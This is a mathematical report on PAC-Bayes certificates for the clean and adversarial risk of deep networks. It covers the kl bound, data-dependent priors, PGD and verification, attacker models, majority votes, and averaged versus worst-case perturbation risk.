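# PAC-Bayes bounds on the adversarial and perturbation-robust risk of deep networks

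## What PAC-Bayes bounds and robust risk are

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on a learned classifier's error rate on unseen data, computed from its training data alone. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes guarantees that hold with high probability over the draw of the data. "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions over classifiers that the bound compares, a prior and a posterior, though the posterior need not come from Bayes's rule. John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester laid the foundations in the late 1990s for ordinary classification error. Later researchers extended the method to a stricter measure of error, which counts the mistakes a classifier makes when someone can alter its input slightly.

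### Training error and clean risk

A neural network f with weights w assigns a class f(x) to an input x whose true class is y. Its clean risk, R(w) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], is the probability that it misclassifies an unmodified, unseen example. We can't compute the clean risk because we don't know the distribution that generates the examples, but we can easily compute the training error, which is the fraction of the n training examples that the network misclassifies.

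If a network is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error on n examples is an unbiased estimate of its clean risk, and a textbook concentration inequality bounds the gap between them by about √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. This no longer holds after training, because the optimizer chooses the weights for their performance on those same examples. The training error is then a biased estimate of the risk, as Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) point out in *Bound to Disagree*. A large network can reach zero training error by memorizing the data.

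The usual way to estimate risk is to hold out a test set. A bound on the difference between training error and risk would make the test set unnecessary, which has some appeal where labelled data are scarce or a regulator wants a guarantee. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, mention medical diagnosis, credit scoring and self-driving vehicles.

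The older way to get such a bound is to require training error and risk to be close for every classifier the optimizer could have picked. With a finite set of candidates, this adds a term to the bound that grows with the logarithm of their number. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, calculates the bound for a toy network with about a million weights, each either −1 or +1, and 10,000 training images. The resulting bound on the error probability is far above 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, since an error probability cannot exceed 1.

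### Prior, posterior and the stochastic classifier

PAC-Bayes theory swaps the single network for a distribution over networks. Before seeing the data, one fixes a prior P over the weights. After training, one chooses a posterior Q, usually a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The logarithm of the number of candidates then gives way to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two,

KL(Q‖P) = the average over w drawn from Q of ln( Q(w)/P(w) ),

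which is zero when Q equals P and grows as the posterior concentrates on weights to which the prior gave little probability. If both are Gaussians with the same standard deviation s in every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s². With s = 0.03, a divergence of 1,000 corresponds to a distance of about 1.3 between the centres, summed over all the weights in the network.

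This suggests making s large, but the noise also affects the certified classifier's predictions. This stochastic classifier, also called the Gibbs classifier, draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction, and its training error R̂(Q) and clean risk R(Q) are averages over that draw. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) reduced its accuracy to 67% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A tight bound needs a posterior that is wide enough to stay near the prior and still classifies well, and these two requirements conflict strongly for large networks.

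Many users would rather have a classifier that gives the same answer each time, such as the majority vote, which outputs the class that networks drawn from Q predict most often. When the vote is wrong on an example, networks holding at least half of the posterior's weight are also wrong on it, so the vote's risk is at most twice that of the stochastic classifier. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) uses this factor of two to get from the stochastic classifier's risk to the vote's. The factor is often pessimistic, because the errors of different networks partly cancel in a vote, but improving on it requires more information about how the networks disagree.

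### The kl bound

The central theorem compares two error rates through the divergence between two biased coins. For numbers q and p between 0 and 1, write

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved a first version of the theorem in 2001, and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, sharpened it to the form now in general use. Fix a prior P without looking at the n examples, which must be independent draws from one distribution, with n at least 8. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples,

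kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

for all posteriors Q at once. The words "at once" carry most of the value. One may search for the posterior with the help of the data, try a thousand of them, even choose the one that minimizes the right-hand side, and the guarantee still covers the winner. The theorem also holds for any loss between 0 and 1, of which classification error is a special case.

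Maurer's proof is short, and its steps show where each condition enters.

1. For one network fixed in advance, the quantity exp(n · kl(training error ‖ risk)) has an average of at most 2√n over random training sets, whatever the risk is.
2. Average this over networks drawn from the prior. Because P does not depend on the data, one may swap the order of the two averages, and the limit 2√n survives.
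3. Replace the prior by a posterior. By Jensen's inequality, the change costs at most a factor exp(KL(Q‖P)), whichever posterior the data lead to.
4. By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity with average at most 2√n exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the theorem.

Step 2 fails if the prior was chosen using the data. Step 1 introduces the 2√n. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a sharper inequality for a single classifier on held-out data, with ln(1/δ) alone, and notes that its derivation does not combine with the PAC-Bayes argument. The extra term loosens the bound only slightly, since with 30,000 examples ln(2√n) ≈ 5.8, while KL divergences are commonly in the hundreds or thousands.

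### From the inequality to a number

The theorem limits the kl between training error and risk, and this limit can be converted into a bound on the risk itself. For a fixed training error q, kl(q‖p) is zero at p = q and strictly increases as p rises above q. The bound on the risk is therefore the largest p for which kl(q‖p) is at most c, where c is the theorem's limit on the kl. This p is written kl⁻¹(q, c). It has no closed-form formula, but it can be computed quickly by bisection.

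Suppose a posterior has a training error of 0.05 on n = 30,000 examples, a divergence of 1,000 from its prior, and that δ = 0.01. The budget is

c = (1,000 + ln(2√30,000/0.01)) / 30,000 = (1,000 + 10.45) / 30,000 ≈ 0.0337.

A risk of 0.10 gives kl(0.05‖0.10) ≈ 0.017, which is under budget, so the true risk could be higher. A risk of 0.15 gives about 0.051, which is over. Repeatedly halving the interval between them leads to 0.127. This is a certificate, a numerical upper bound on the risk that holds with a stated probability. Here, with 99% probability, the stochastic classifier errs on at most 12.7% of unseen examples. The bound for the majority vote is twice as large, 25.4%. Almost all of the gap between 0.05 and 0.127 comes from the KL term; with KL = 0 and everything else unchanged, the certificate would be 0.056.

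Since bisection is awkward inside a training loop, people often use explicit upper bounds on kl⁻¹. The best known, the square-root form in the last row below, follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)². The other two use finer inequalities; García-Pérez and colleagues introduced the one in the second row.

| Limit on the clean risk, with budget c | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| kl⁻¹(R̂, c), found numerically | 0.127 |
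| R̂ + c + √(2R̂c) | 0.142 |
| ( √(R̂ + c/2) + √(c/2) )² | 0.151 |
| R̂ + √(c/2) | 0.180 |

The choice between the kl and square-root forms matters more when the training error is small. At zero training error and the same budget, the kl form gives 0.033 and the square-root form gives 0.130. Alquier stresses that the kl bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n in this regime, while the square-root bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and that deep networks often fit their training data perfectly.

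R̂(Q) is an average over infinitely many networks, so it has to be estimated from M weight draws. A second, inner kl inversion accounts for the uncertainty of that estimate and uses part of the failure probability. García-Pérez and colleagues used 150,000 draws. At a training error of 0.05, that many draws add about 0.002 to the upper bound on R̂(Q) before the outer inversion, so the main drawback is computing time.

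### Data-dependent priors

A prior centred on a random initialization contains no information about the task, and training moves the network's weights far from that initialization, so the KL divergence is large and the certificate poor. To avoid this, Seeger proposed in 2002 splitting the data in two, training the prior on the first part, and computing the bound on the second. Given the first part, the prior is fixed and does not depend on the second, so the theorem applies with n counting only the second part. The posterior can still be trained on all the data.

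Two made-up runs on 60,000 examples, both with a training error of 0.05, illustrate the trade-off. The first uses a random initialization as the prior and all 60,000 examples in the bound. Its divergence is 5,000 and its certificate is 0.189. The second, which is the worked example above, uses half the data to choose the prior and the other half in the bound. Its divergence is 1,000 and its certificate is 0.127. As a rough rule, splitting the data lowers the certificate whenever it reduces the divergence by a larger factor than it reduces n.

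If a data-dependent prior is already so good that the posterior need not move, the KL term is zero and the certificate amounts to an ordinary held-out test. García-Pérez and colleagues object to data-dependent priors on CIFAR-10 for this reason, noting that in earlier work by María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues the posteriors barely moved from their priors and performed no better. The certificates are still valid, but they are less informative about why the network generalizes, and they lose the advantage of not having to set data aside.

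Computed bounds on clean error have been non-vacuous since 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy certified stochastic networks on MNIST handwritten digits at 0.16 to 0.22, against a measured error of around 0.03. Alquier reports that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later lowered the MNIST bound to 0.0279. On CIFAR-10 the gap between bound and test error is still wide. Göring and colleagues list a certificate of 17.36% from Bazinet and colleagues for a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8%. This certificate covers the deterministic network through a simpler surrogate, which can come from PAC-Bayes or from a compression method.

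### Perturbations and robust risk

None of this covers inputs that someone has altered. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate network misclassify an image. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

A definition of robustness must specify which input changes count, usually those within a ball of radius ε around the input in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 ball contains every perturbation v whose Euclidean length is at most ε, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The ℓ∞ ball contains every v that changes each coordinate by at most ε, so an attacker can change all of them by that much. The same radius therefore allows very different perturbations in the two norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, a common setting,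 are at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from its center. Neither ball captures which changes are imperceptible to humans, and a certificate for one radius and norm does not automatically hold for another.

Robust risk, also called adversarial risk, is the probability that at least one allowed perturbation of an unseen example makes the classifier err:

R_ε(w) = Pr[ some v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + v) ≠ y ].

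Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, use this definition and observe that it reduces to ordinary risk at ε = 0. Robust risk is never below clean risk, because the zero perturbation is always allowed, and it cannot decrease as ε grows. For a stochastic classifier, the definition must also specify what the attacker knows. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, draw the weights first and then take the worst perturbation for those weights. The resulting risk is at least as high as it would be if the attacker had to choose a perturbation before the draw, and usually higher.

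### PGD and adversarial training

Training errors are trivial to count for clean inputs, but counting robust errors requires finding the worst point in a ball with thousands of dimensions around each example, which is intractable to do exactly for deep networks. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), due to Aleksander Madry and colleagues. It starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss (for the ℓ∞ norm, the sign of the gradient with respect to the input), projecting the result back into the ball if it has left. If the network misclassifies the final point, the example counts as a robust error.

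PGD can miss a harmful perturbation that a better search or another starting point might find, so the error rate under PGD is a lower bound on the true worst-case error. The certificate kl⁻¹(R̂, c) rises with R̂, so underestimating the training error makes the certificate too low. If in the example above PGD had found errors on 5% of the training points and the true robust training error were 10%, the calculation would report 0.127, but the theorem would justify only a bound of 0.195. Two ways to avoid this problem recur in this report. One is to bound an easier quantity, such as the averaged risk of Viallard and colleagues, in which the perturbation is a random draw. The other is to change the classifier so that one can prove its stability, as Mustafa and colleagues do with randomized smoothing, which predicts the class the network outputs most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input.

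PGD is also the main ingredient of adversarial training, the most widely used way to make a network robust. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss within each example's ball,

minimize over w: the average over training examples of max{ loss(w, x + v, y) : ‖v‖ ≤ ε }.

The loss is a differentiable substitute for classification error, such as cross-entropy. In each round, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and stochastic gradient descent then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs. This improves robustness on unseen data, but less than one would expect from the training results. Xu and Zhang describe robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed test inputs starts to fall late in training, often just after a cut in the learning rate, while the adversarial loss on the training set keeps decreasing.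 The robust generalization gap (robust risk on unseen data minus robust error on the training data) then widens with every further epoch.

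## PAC-Bayes bounds with a worst-case loss

The kl bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, and failure under attack is such a loss. For a network f with weights w and an example (x, y), let

ℓ_ε(w, x, y) = 1 if some v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + v) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.

The ball around x contains infinitely many perturbations, but they collapse into one number for each network and example. The average of ℓ_ε over unseen examples is the robust risk R_ε(w), and its average over the n training examples is the robust training error R̂_ε(w). Write R_ε(Q) and R̂_ε(Q) for the averages of these two quantities over networks drawn from the posterior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once,

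kl( R̂_ε(Q) ‖ R_ε(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

*Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023) starts from this inequality, which it derives by substituting the adversarial loss into the classical theorem.

### What carries over from the clean bound

The proof of the kl bound uses the loss only in the first step, which concerns one network fixed in advance. This step needs only two facts about that network: the n values of ℓ_ε are independent, because each depends on a single example, and each has mean R_ε(w). The later steps (swapping the averages, replacing the prior by the posterior, Markov's inequality) involve only the weights.

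The sample size n is still the number of original examples, however many perturbations the attacker can choose from. The KL divergence still compares two distributions over weights, and the bound has no term for the perturbation radius or the input dimension. By contrast, Viallard and colleagues point out that the bounds of Dong Yin and colleagues, which use Rademacher complexity (how well a class of functions can fit random labels), have an unavoidable polynomial dependence on the input dimension.

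The bounds require the worst-case loss to have a well-defined average, which a maximum over infinitely many perturbations may not have. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives sufficient conditions for this. In binary classification, networks with continuous activation functions meet them, provided a tie counts as an error.

Xu and Zhang prove an additive version for any loss bounded by a constant C:

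average robust loss on unseen data ≤ average robust loss on the training data + KL(Q‖P)/β + βC²/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/β.

The bound requires β > 0 to be fixed before seeing the data. The recommended β is of order √n, but the constant factor matters a lot. With 30,000 examples, a divergence of 1,000 and β = √n ≈ 173, the KL term alone is 5.8, while the best β, about 15,500, gives a total gap of 0.13. The bound also requires a bounded loss, which excludes plain cross-entropy, the usual loss in adversarial training. Cross-entropy needs a different concentration argument.

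The formula stays the same, but its inputs get worse. The stochastic classifier in the previous section's worked example had a clean certificate of 0.127. If its robust training error is 0.40, its robust certificate is 0.53. According to Mustafa et al. (2023), this increase in the training term is why PAC-Bayes bounds often become vacuous under attack. The divergence may also grow if robust weights lie further from the prior than accurate ones.

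### Attack error and verified error

Computing R̂_ε(Q) for a deep network requires an average over the posterior and a maximum over the ball. Sampling weights approximates the average with an error that can be bounded. The maximum is harder to compute, and using the PGD error Â(Q) in its place can underestimate R̂_ε(Q). Let c be the right-hand side of the theorem. The argument for the substitution is as follows.

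1. With probability at least 1 − δ, R_ε(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹(R̂_ε(Q), c).
2. The function kl⁻¹(q, c) increases with q.
3. Every perturbation that PGD finds lies in the ball, so Â(Q) ≤ R̂_ε(Q).
4. By 2 and 3, kl⁻¹(Â(Q), c) ≤ kl⁻¹(R̂_ε(Q), c).

By Premise 1, the robust risk is below kl⁻¹(R̂_ε(Q), c), and by line 4, so is the PGD-based number. These two upper bounds don't determine whether the robust risk is below the PGD-based number.

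Verification reverses premise 3. Let V̂(Q) be the error rate when an example counts as correct only if someone has proved that no allowed perturbation changes the right answer. Then V̂(Q) ≥ R̂_ε(Q), and the inequalities chain together:

R_ε(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹(R̂_ε(Q), c) ≤ kl⁻¹(V̂(Q), c).

If the step size, number of steps and rule for random starts are fixed in advance, PGD assigns each network and example a loss of 0 or 1. The theorem applies to that loss, so kl⁻¹(Â(Q), c) bounds the error that the same procedure would cause on unseen data. But a real attacker may use another procedure, and Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, recall that models once thought robust later fell to stronger attacks. Training makes the problem worse, because an optimizer can find a posterior with low PGD error by choosing weights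 on which PGD misses adversarial examples. The bound holds for all posteriors at once, but this protects only against overfitting the examples, not against a loss that misses errors. Mustafa and colleagues make the same objection to earlier training methods derived from PAC-Bayes, including that of Viallard and colleagues. They argue that these methods do well in experiments but guarantee nothing about the population's adversarial risk.

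### The price of verification

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, state the verification problem for a single input as deciding whether the network assigns the same class to every point in a neighbourhood of a correctly classified example. Exact verifiers, based on mixed-integer programming or logical constraint solvers, find an adversarial example whenever one exists, but Mustafa and colleagues note that the mixed-integer kind does not scale to large networks. Conservative verifiers need less computation because they check a simpler set that contains all the outputs the network could produce. They never pass an unsafe input, but for expressive networks they tend to reject robust inputs. Each such rejection adds to V̂(Q), so the certificate is looser but still valid.

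PAC-Bayes multiplies the number of verifications, because the training term averages over networks as well as examples. With 150,000 weight draws and 30,000 examples, there are 4.5 billion verifications, which would take about 143 years at one second each. With 1,000 draws it would still take almost a year, and the sampling error would no longer be negligible. If the verified error over those draws were 0.05 and we allowed an additional failure probability of 0.01 for the sampling, the certificate would rise from 0.127 to about 0.163.

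Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid sampling error by verifying many networks together. They draw a weight vector, put a small box around it in weight space, and propagate the box of weights and the box of inputs through the network layer by layer, keeping upper and lower limits on every unit. If the final limits guarantee that the correct class scores highest, every network in the weight box classifies every allowed input correctly. The posterior probabilities of disjoint boxes that pass this test add up to a lower bound on what they call probabilistic robustness, the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is correct throughout the input set. One minus this probability, averaged over the training examples, is R̂_ε(Q), so their lower bound could supply a valid training term for the theorem without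 any sampling failure probability.

The method works on moderately sized networks. For collision-avoidance networks with about 5,000 parameters, Wicker and colleagues verify key properties in under a second. With adversarial training, they get nontrivial certificates for convolutional networks with 471,000 parameters on a two-class set of colour traffic-sign images.

Boxes are harder to use when the network has many weights. Under a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight. With 471,000 weights, a box centred on the posterior mean must therefore extend about 4.8 standard deviations either way in every weight to hold half of the probability, and the verifier must prove safety for every combination of weights inside it. If the posterior consists of finitely many sampled weight vectors, Wicker and colleagues avoid this difficulty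 by shrinking the boxes to points. A PAC-Bayes bound with a Gaussian prior cannot use this approach, because the KL divergence from a continuous prior to a finite set of points is infinite.

Even with better verifiers, the drawn networks must themselves be robust. Weight noise makes this harder, as Mustafa and colleagues prove for linear models with the hinge loss, which grows linearly once an example's margin falls below a threshold. In a linear model with weights w, the worst perturbation of Euclidean length ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not change the average score, but it lengthens the weight vector on average, so the same perturbation lowers the score more. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so adding noise of standard deviation 0.03 to each weight of a vector of length 1 raises its typical length to about 1.9 and nearly doubles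 the drop in score. A posterior wide enough to stay near the prior may therefore produce networks that are less robust. Mustafa and colleagues address this by applying randomized smoothing to each drawn network and using the certified loss, which counts an example as an error whenever the prediction is wrong or they cannot prove it stable.

### Whether the attacker sees the weights

Up to here the attacker has known the weights. The loss ℓ_ε takes the worst perturbation for each network separately, so R_ε(Q) describes an attacker who sees the draw and then chooses. An attacker who has to commit before the draw can only choose the perturbation that fools the largest share of the posterior. For one example, the two success rates are

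- seeing the draw: average over w of max over v of 1[f(x + v) ≠ y],
- committing first: max over v of average over w of 1[f(x + v) ≠ y].

Here 1[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first rate is never smaller, because each network's error at any perturbation v₀ in the ball is at most its worst error over the ball. The average error at v₀ is therefore at most the average of the worst errors, including when v₀ is the perturbation a committed attacker would pick.

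A small example by Meunier and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. All points of class −1 sit at 0 on a line, points of class +1 sit at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the two classes are equally common. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Each has a clean risk of 1/4 and a robust risk of 1. If a fair coin chooses between them, the attacker can still move every point of class +1 to 0, where both classifiers get it wrong. Moving a point of class −1 to the left fools only the first classifier, and moving it to the right fools only the second. The committed attacker therefore succeeds with probability (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4, while the attacker who sees the coin always succeeds. Choosing the move at random does not raise the committed attacker's 3/4, and Meunier and colleagues prove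 in general that a randomized attacker has no more power against a fixed mixture than one who moves each point deterministically.

Meunier and colleagues define adversarial risk with the committed attacker, as does *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), while Mustafa and colleagues let the attacker see the draw. The theorem directly covers only the attacker who sees the draw. Its proof requires an average over w of a loss defined separately for each w, and the committed attacker's success rate does not have this form because its maximum is taken outside the average. But that rate is at most R_ε(Q), so any certificate for R_ε(Q) also covers the committed attacker, though possibly with slack. Viallard and colleagues take this route for a finite set of sampled perturbations, bounding the risk when one perturbation is applied to the whole posterior by the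 average of each voter's own worst case.

The realistic attacker depends on how the network is deployed. An outsider can't know the weights in advance if the operator draws new ones for each prediction, but an attacker can study the network if the operator draws weights once and ships the result. In that case, the certificate holds on average over the possible draws, which is weaker than a guarantee for the shipped network.

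### The majority vote

The factor of two that links the clean risks of the vote and the stochastic classifier survives the change of loss. Suppose the vote errs at some allowed perturbation v of an example, by choosing a class other than y. At x + v, then, class y has no more posterior probability behind it than the class that won, so it has at most half. Networks holding at least half of the posterior err at this same v, and ℓ_ε equals 1 for each of them. The average of ℓ_ε over the posterior is therefore at least 1/2 on every example where an attack on the vote can succeed. Averaging over unseen examples gives

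robust risk of the majority vote ≤ 2 R_ε(Q).

The proof works for any number of classes. It also works with the committed attacker's risk in place of R_ε(Q), because all the networks in question fail at one common perturbation. That version is at least as tight and sometimes much tighter. For example, if three equally weighted networks can each be fooled on some input, but no perturbation fools two of them, the vote is never wrong on that input. An attacker who sees the draw always succeeds, so the bound for the vote there is 2. An attacker who commits to a perturbation before the draw succeeds a third of the time, which gives a bound of 2/3.

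The argument depends on counting votes, but many ensembles average class probabilities instead. Wicker and colleagues use such an average in their second notion, decision robustness, which requires the averaged prediction to be safe for every allowed input. With averaging, a few confident networks can determine the prediction. If a third of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.01 and the others give it 0.6, the average is about 0.40, so in a two-class problem the ensemble is wrong although only a third of its members are. Viallard and colleagues use voters that output numbers between −1 and 1. They restore the factor of two by replacing each voter's 0–1 error with a linear loss, which is at least 1/2 on average whenever the averaged output has the wrong sign.

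A vote bound is useful only if the certificate for the stochastic classifier is below 1/2. In the worked example, that requires a verified training error below about 0.37. The bound also applies only to the exact vote. Viallard and colleagues can compute the exact vote because they use a finite set of decision trees. A Gaussian posterior over network weights has infinitely many voters, so any vote over sampled networks is an approximation.

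### One fixed network

The theorem does not cover the single network that most people deploy, often the one at the centre of the posterior. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues state that inverting the kl bound certifies the randomised predictor. The centre and its close neighbours hold almost none of the probability of a wide posterior, so they could fail on many inputs with little effect on R_ε(Q). For a linear model with the hinge loss, Jensen's inequality rules this out, because the worst-case loss is convex in the weights and the centre therefore does at least as well as the average draw. Deep networks lack this convexity, so bounds for a fixed network must instead limit how much weight noise can change its outputs, and that limit depends on the norms of the weight matrices.

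A bound from held-out data is simpler and has no KL term, but the held-out examples can't be used for training. If the network is independent of 30,000 held-out examples and its verified error on them is 0.05, its robust risk is at most 0.054 at δ = 0.01. Walker and Lomuscio also fix the network independently of the sample, but they use verification to tighten a bound on clean risk. Their bound gets tighter as the probability of the input region where a verifier has proved the network correct increases. They assume this probability is known and leave estimating it to future work.

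The table gives the conclusions for each predictor, with c as above. The numbers use the worked example's budget and a verified training error V̂(Q) of 0.10.

| Predictor | PGD error as training term | Verified error as training term |
|---|---|---|
| Network drawn from Q, attacker sees the weights | Limits error under that same attack only | Robust risk ≤ kl⁻¹(V̂(Q), c) = 0.195 |
| Network drawn from Q, attacker commits before the draw | No bound on robust risk | The same limit, 0.195, possibly loose |
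| Majority vote under Q | No bound on robust risk | Twice the limit, 0.39 |
| One fixed network, such as the centre of Q | No bound on robust risk | No bound without a weight-noise argument or fresh data |

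## Average-case and worst-case risk under perturbation

If the perturbation is a random draw, sampling can estimate a classifier's error without a verifier or an attack. Viallard and colleagues bound risks of this kind. How useful such a bound is for assessing the risk from an attacker depends on how far the random-draw risk can lie below the robust risk.

### Averaged risk and averaged-max risk

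For each example (x, y), choose a distribution ω over the perturbations v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε. It may depend on the example, so the noise could be stronger in dark images, or could cluster around a perturbation that an attack has found. Let f be a fixed classifier, either a single network or a majority vote, and write

p(x, y) = Pr[ f(x + v) ≠ y ], with v drawn from ω.

For a given example, p is the share of perturbations, weighted by ω, that make f err. The averaged risk is the average of p over unseen examples, which equals the probability that f errs on a random example under a perturbation drawn from ω.

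Viallard and colleagues consider this risk optimistic, since a single draw can easily miss a harmful perturbation. They therefore also define the averaged-max risk, the probability that at least one of k independent draws causes an error. All k draws are harmless with probability (1 − p)^k, so

averaged-max risk with k draws = average over examples of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For any k′ ≤ k, the risks are ordered as follows:

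averaged risk ≤ averaged-max risk with k′ draws ≤ averaged-max risk with k draws ≤ robust risk.

It is enough to prove this for one example and then average.

1. With one draw, 1 − (1 − p) = p, so the averaged risk is the averaged-max risk for k = 1.
2. Since 1 − p lies between 0 and 1, the power (1 − p)^k cannot rise as k grows, and so 1 − (1 − p)^k cannot fall.
3. If f is right on the whole ball, then p = 0 and every quantity is 0. If f is wrong somewhere in the ball, the worst-case loss ℓ_ε is 1, and no probability exceeds 1.

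Step 3 requires every draw to lie in the ball. The averaged-max risk is at most k times the averaged risk, because 1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ kp. The robust risk has no similar bound in terms of the averaged-max risk. Even as k goes to infinity, the averaged-max risk only approaches the share of examples with p > 0, which leaves out examples whose harmful perturbations have total probability zero under ω.

The averaged risk of a stochastic classifier is the same whether the operator draws the weights before or after the perturbation, because the order of the two averages does not matter. The distinction between an attacker who sees the weights and one who commits first therefore disappears. With k > 1 perturbations, the chance of at least one error can depend on whether all k are tested on the same network. By Jensen's inequality, drawing fresh weights for each perturbation gives an equal or higher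 chance of at least one error.

### The total variation bound

Viallard and colleagues also prove a relation in the other direction. Let Δ be the distribution of randomly perturbed examples (x + v, y), and let Π be the distribution of worst-case examples (x + v*, y), where v* is a perturbation in the ball that makes f err if any does. The averaged risk is the probability under Δ that f misclassifies its input, and the robust risk is the probability of the same event under Π. The total variation distance TV(Π, Δ) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Hence

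robust risk ≤ averaged risk + TV(Π, Δ).

A bound on this distance would turn a certificate for the averaged risk into one for the robust risk. The distance need not be large. As a toy example, suppose each of two classes is Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction, f is linear, and the attacker shifts every point by ε towards the boundary. If ε = s/2 and there are 784 dimensions, the random noise barely changes the data distribution, and the distance is about 0.20.

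That calculation used the density of the data, which nobody knows for images. Mustafa and colleagues object that the distance is "very hard to estimate in practice". To sample from Π, one must find the worst perturbation of each example, which is the search that the averaged risk was supposed to avoid. Π also changes with the classifier, so an estimate made before training doesn't apply afterward. Even with perfect samples from both distributions, one would need an upper bound on the difference over all events, and testing any one event gives only a lower bound. Comparing the samples directly also fails, because with continuous noise in hundreds of dimensions, no randomly perturbed image coincides with a worst-case one, so the two sets of samples are at distance 1 whatever the true distance is.

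The distance is also at least as large as the gap between the two risks, since misclassification is one of the events it ranges over. It is therefore large whenever the averaged risk is badly misleading.

### A linear classifier in 784 dimensions

A linear classifier on MNIST images, which have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, correctly classifies a point at distance 0.2ε from its decision boundary. The allowed perturbations form the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, and the random perturbation ω is uniform over this ball. The worst perturbation moves the point straight towards the boundary and ends 0.8ε past it, so the classifier always errs in the worst case.

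A random draw causes an error only if its component towards the boundary exceeds 0.2ε. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so the draw is almost as long as the attacker's perturbation, but its length is spread over 784 directions. In d dimensions, the component in any one direction has standard deviation ε/√(d + 2), here about 0.036ε. The boundary is therefore 5.6 standard deviations away, and a draw crosses it with probability about 8 × 10⁻⁹. With 100 draws, the averaged-max loss is still below one in a million.

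At distance 0.1ε, a single draw produces an error with probability about 0.0025. The chance of at least one error in 100 draws is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22, and 10,000 draws would almost certainly find one. More draws help near the boundary but soon stop helping as the distance grows.

This result depends on the dimension. In two dimensions, a random draw crosses a boundary at distance 0.2ε about 37% of the time. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the error probability at 0.1ε falls from 0.0025 to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. For a boundary at distance tε, the probability shrinks roughly like (1 − t²)^(d/2), so the number of draws needed to find an error grows exponentially with the dimension.

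Deep networks are not linear, but measurements show a similar gap. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon et al., 2022) reports results for a conventionally trained network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The network classified 94.4% of clean test images correctly and 91.3% of images with uniform random noise, but only 1.25% under PGD.

The choice of ω matters as much as the dimension. Viallard and colleagues run an attack such as PGD on the majority vote under the prior, then add uniform noise of at most 0.01 per pixel to the perturbation it finds, rather than spreading the noise over the whole ball. In the linear example with ε = 1, if the attack finds the worst perturbation, it crosses the boundary by 0.8. The noise can push the point back by at most 0.01 × √784 = 0.28, so every draw errs and the averaged loss equals the worst-case loss. Some draws may leave the ball,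 and these must be projected back for the ordering to hold at radius ε. The two losses may also differ if the posterior's boundary faces a different direction from the prior's, because the attack on the prior then centres the noise on the wrong perturbation.

### Notions between the average and the worst case

Robey and colleagues propose to ignore an example's harmful perturbations if they are rare enough. Under their definition, called probabilistic robustness, an example counts as an error if p(x, y), the share of its perturbations that the classifier gets wrong, exceeds a fixed tolerance ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier must be right on at least 99% of the perturbations around an example, and the risk is the share of examples where it does not meet this requirement.

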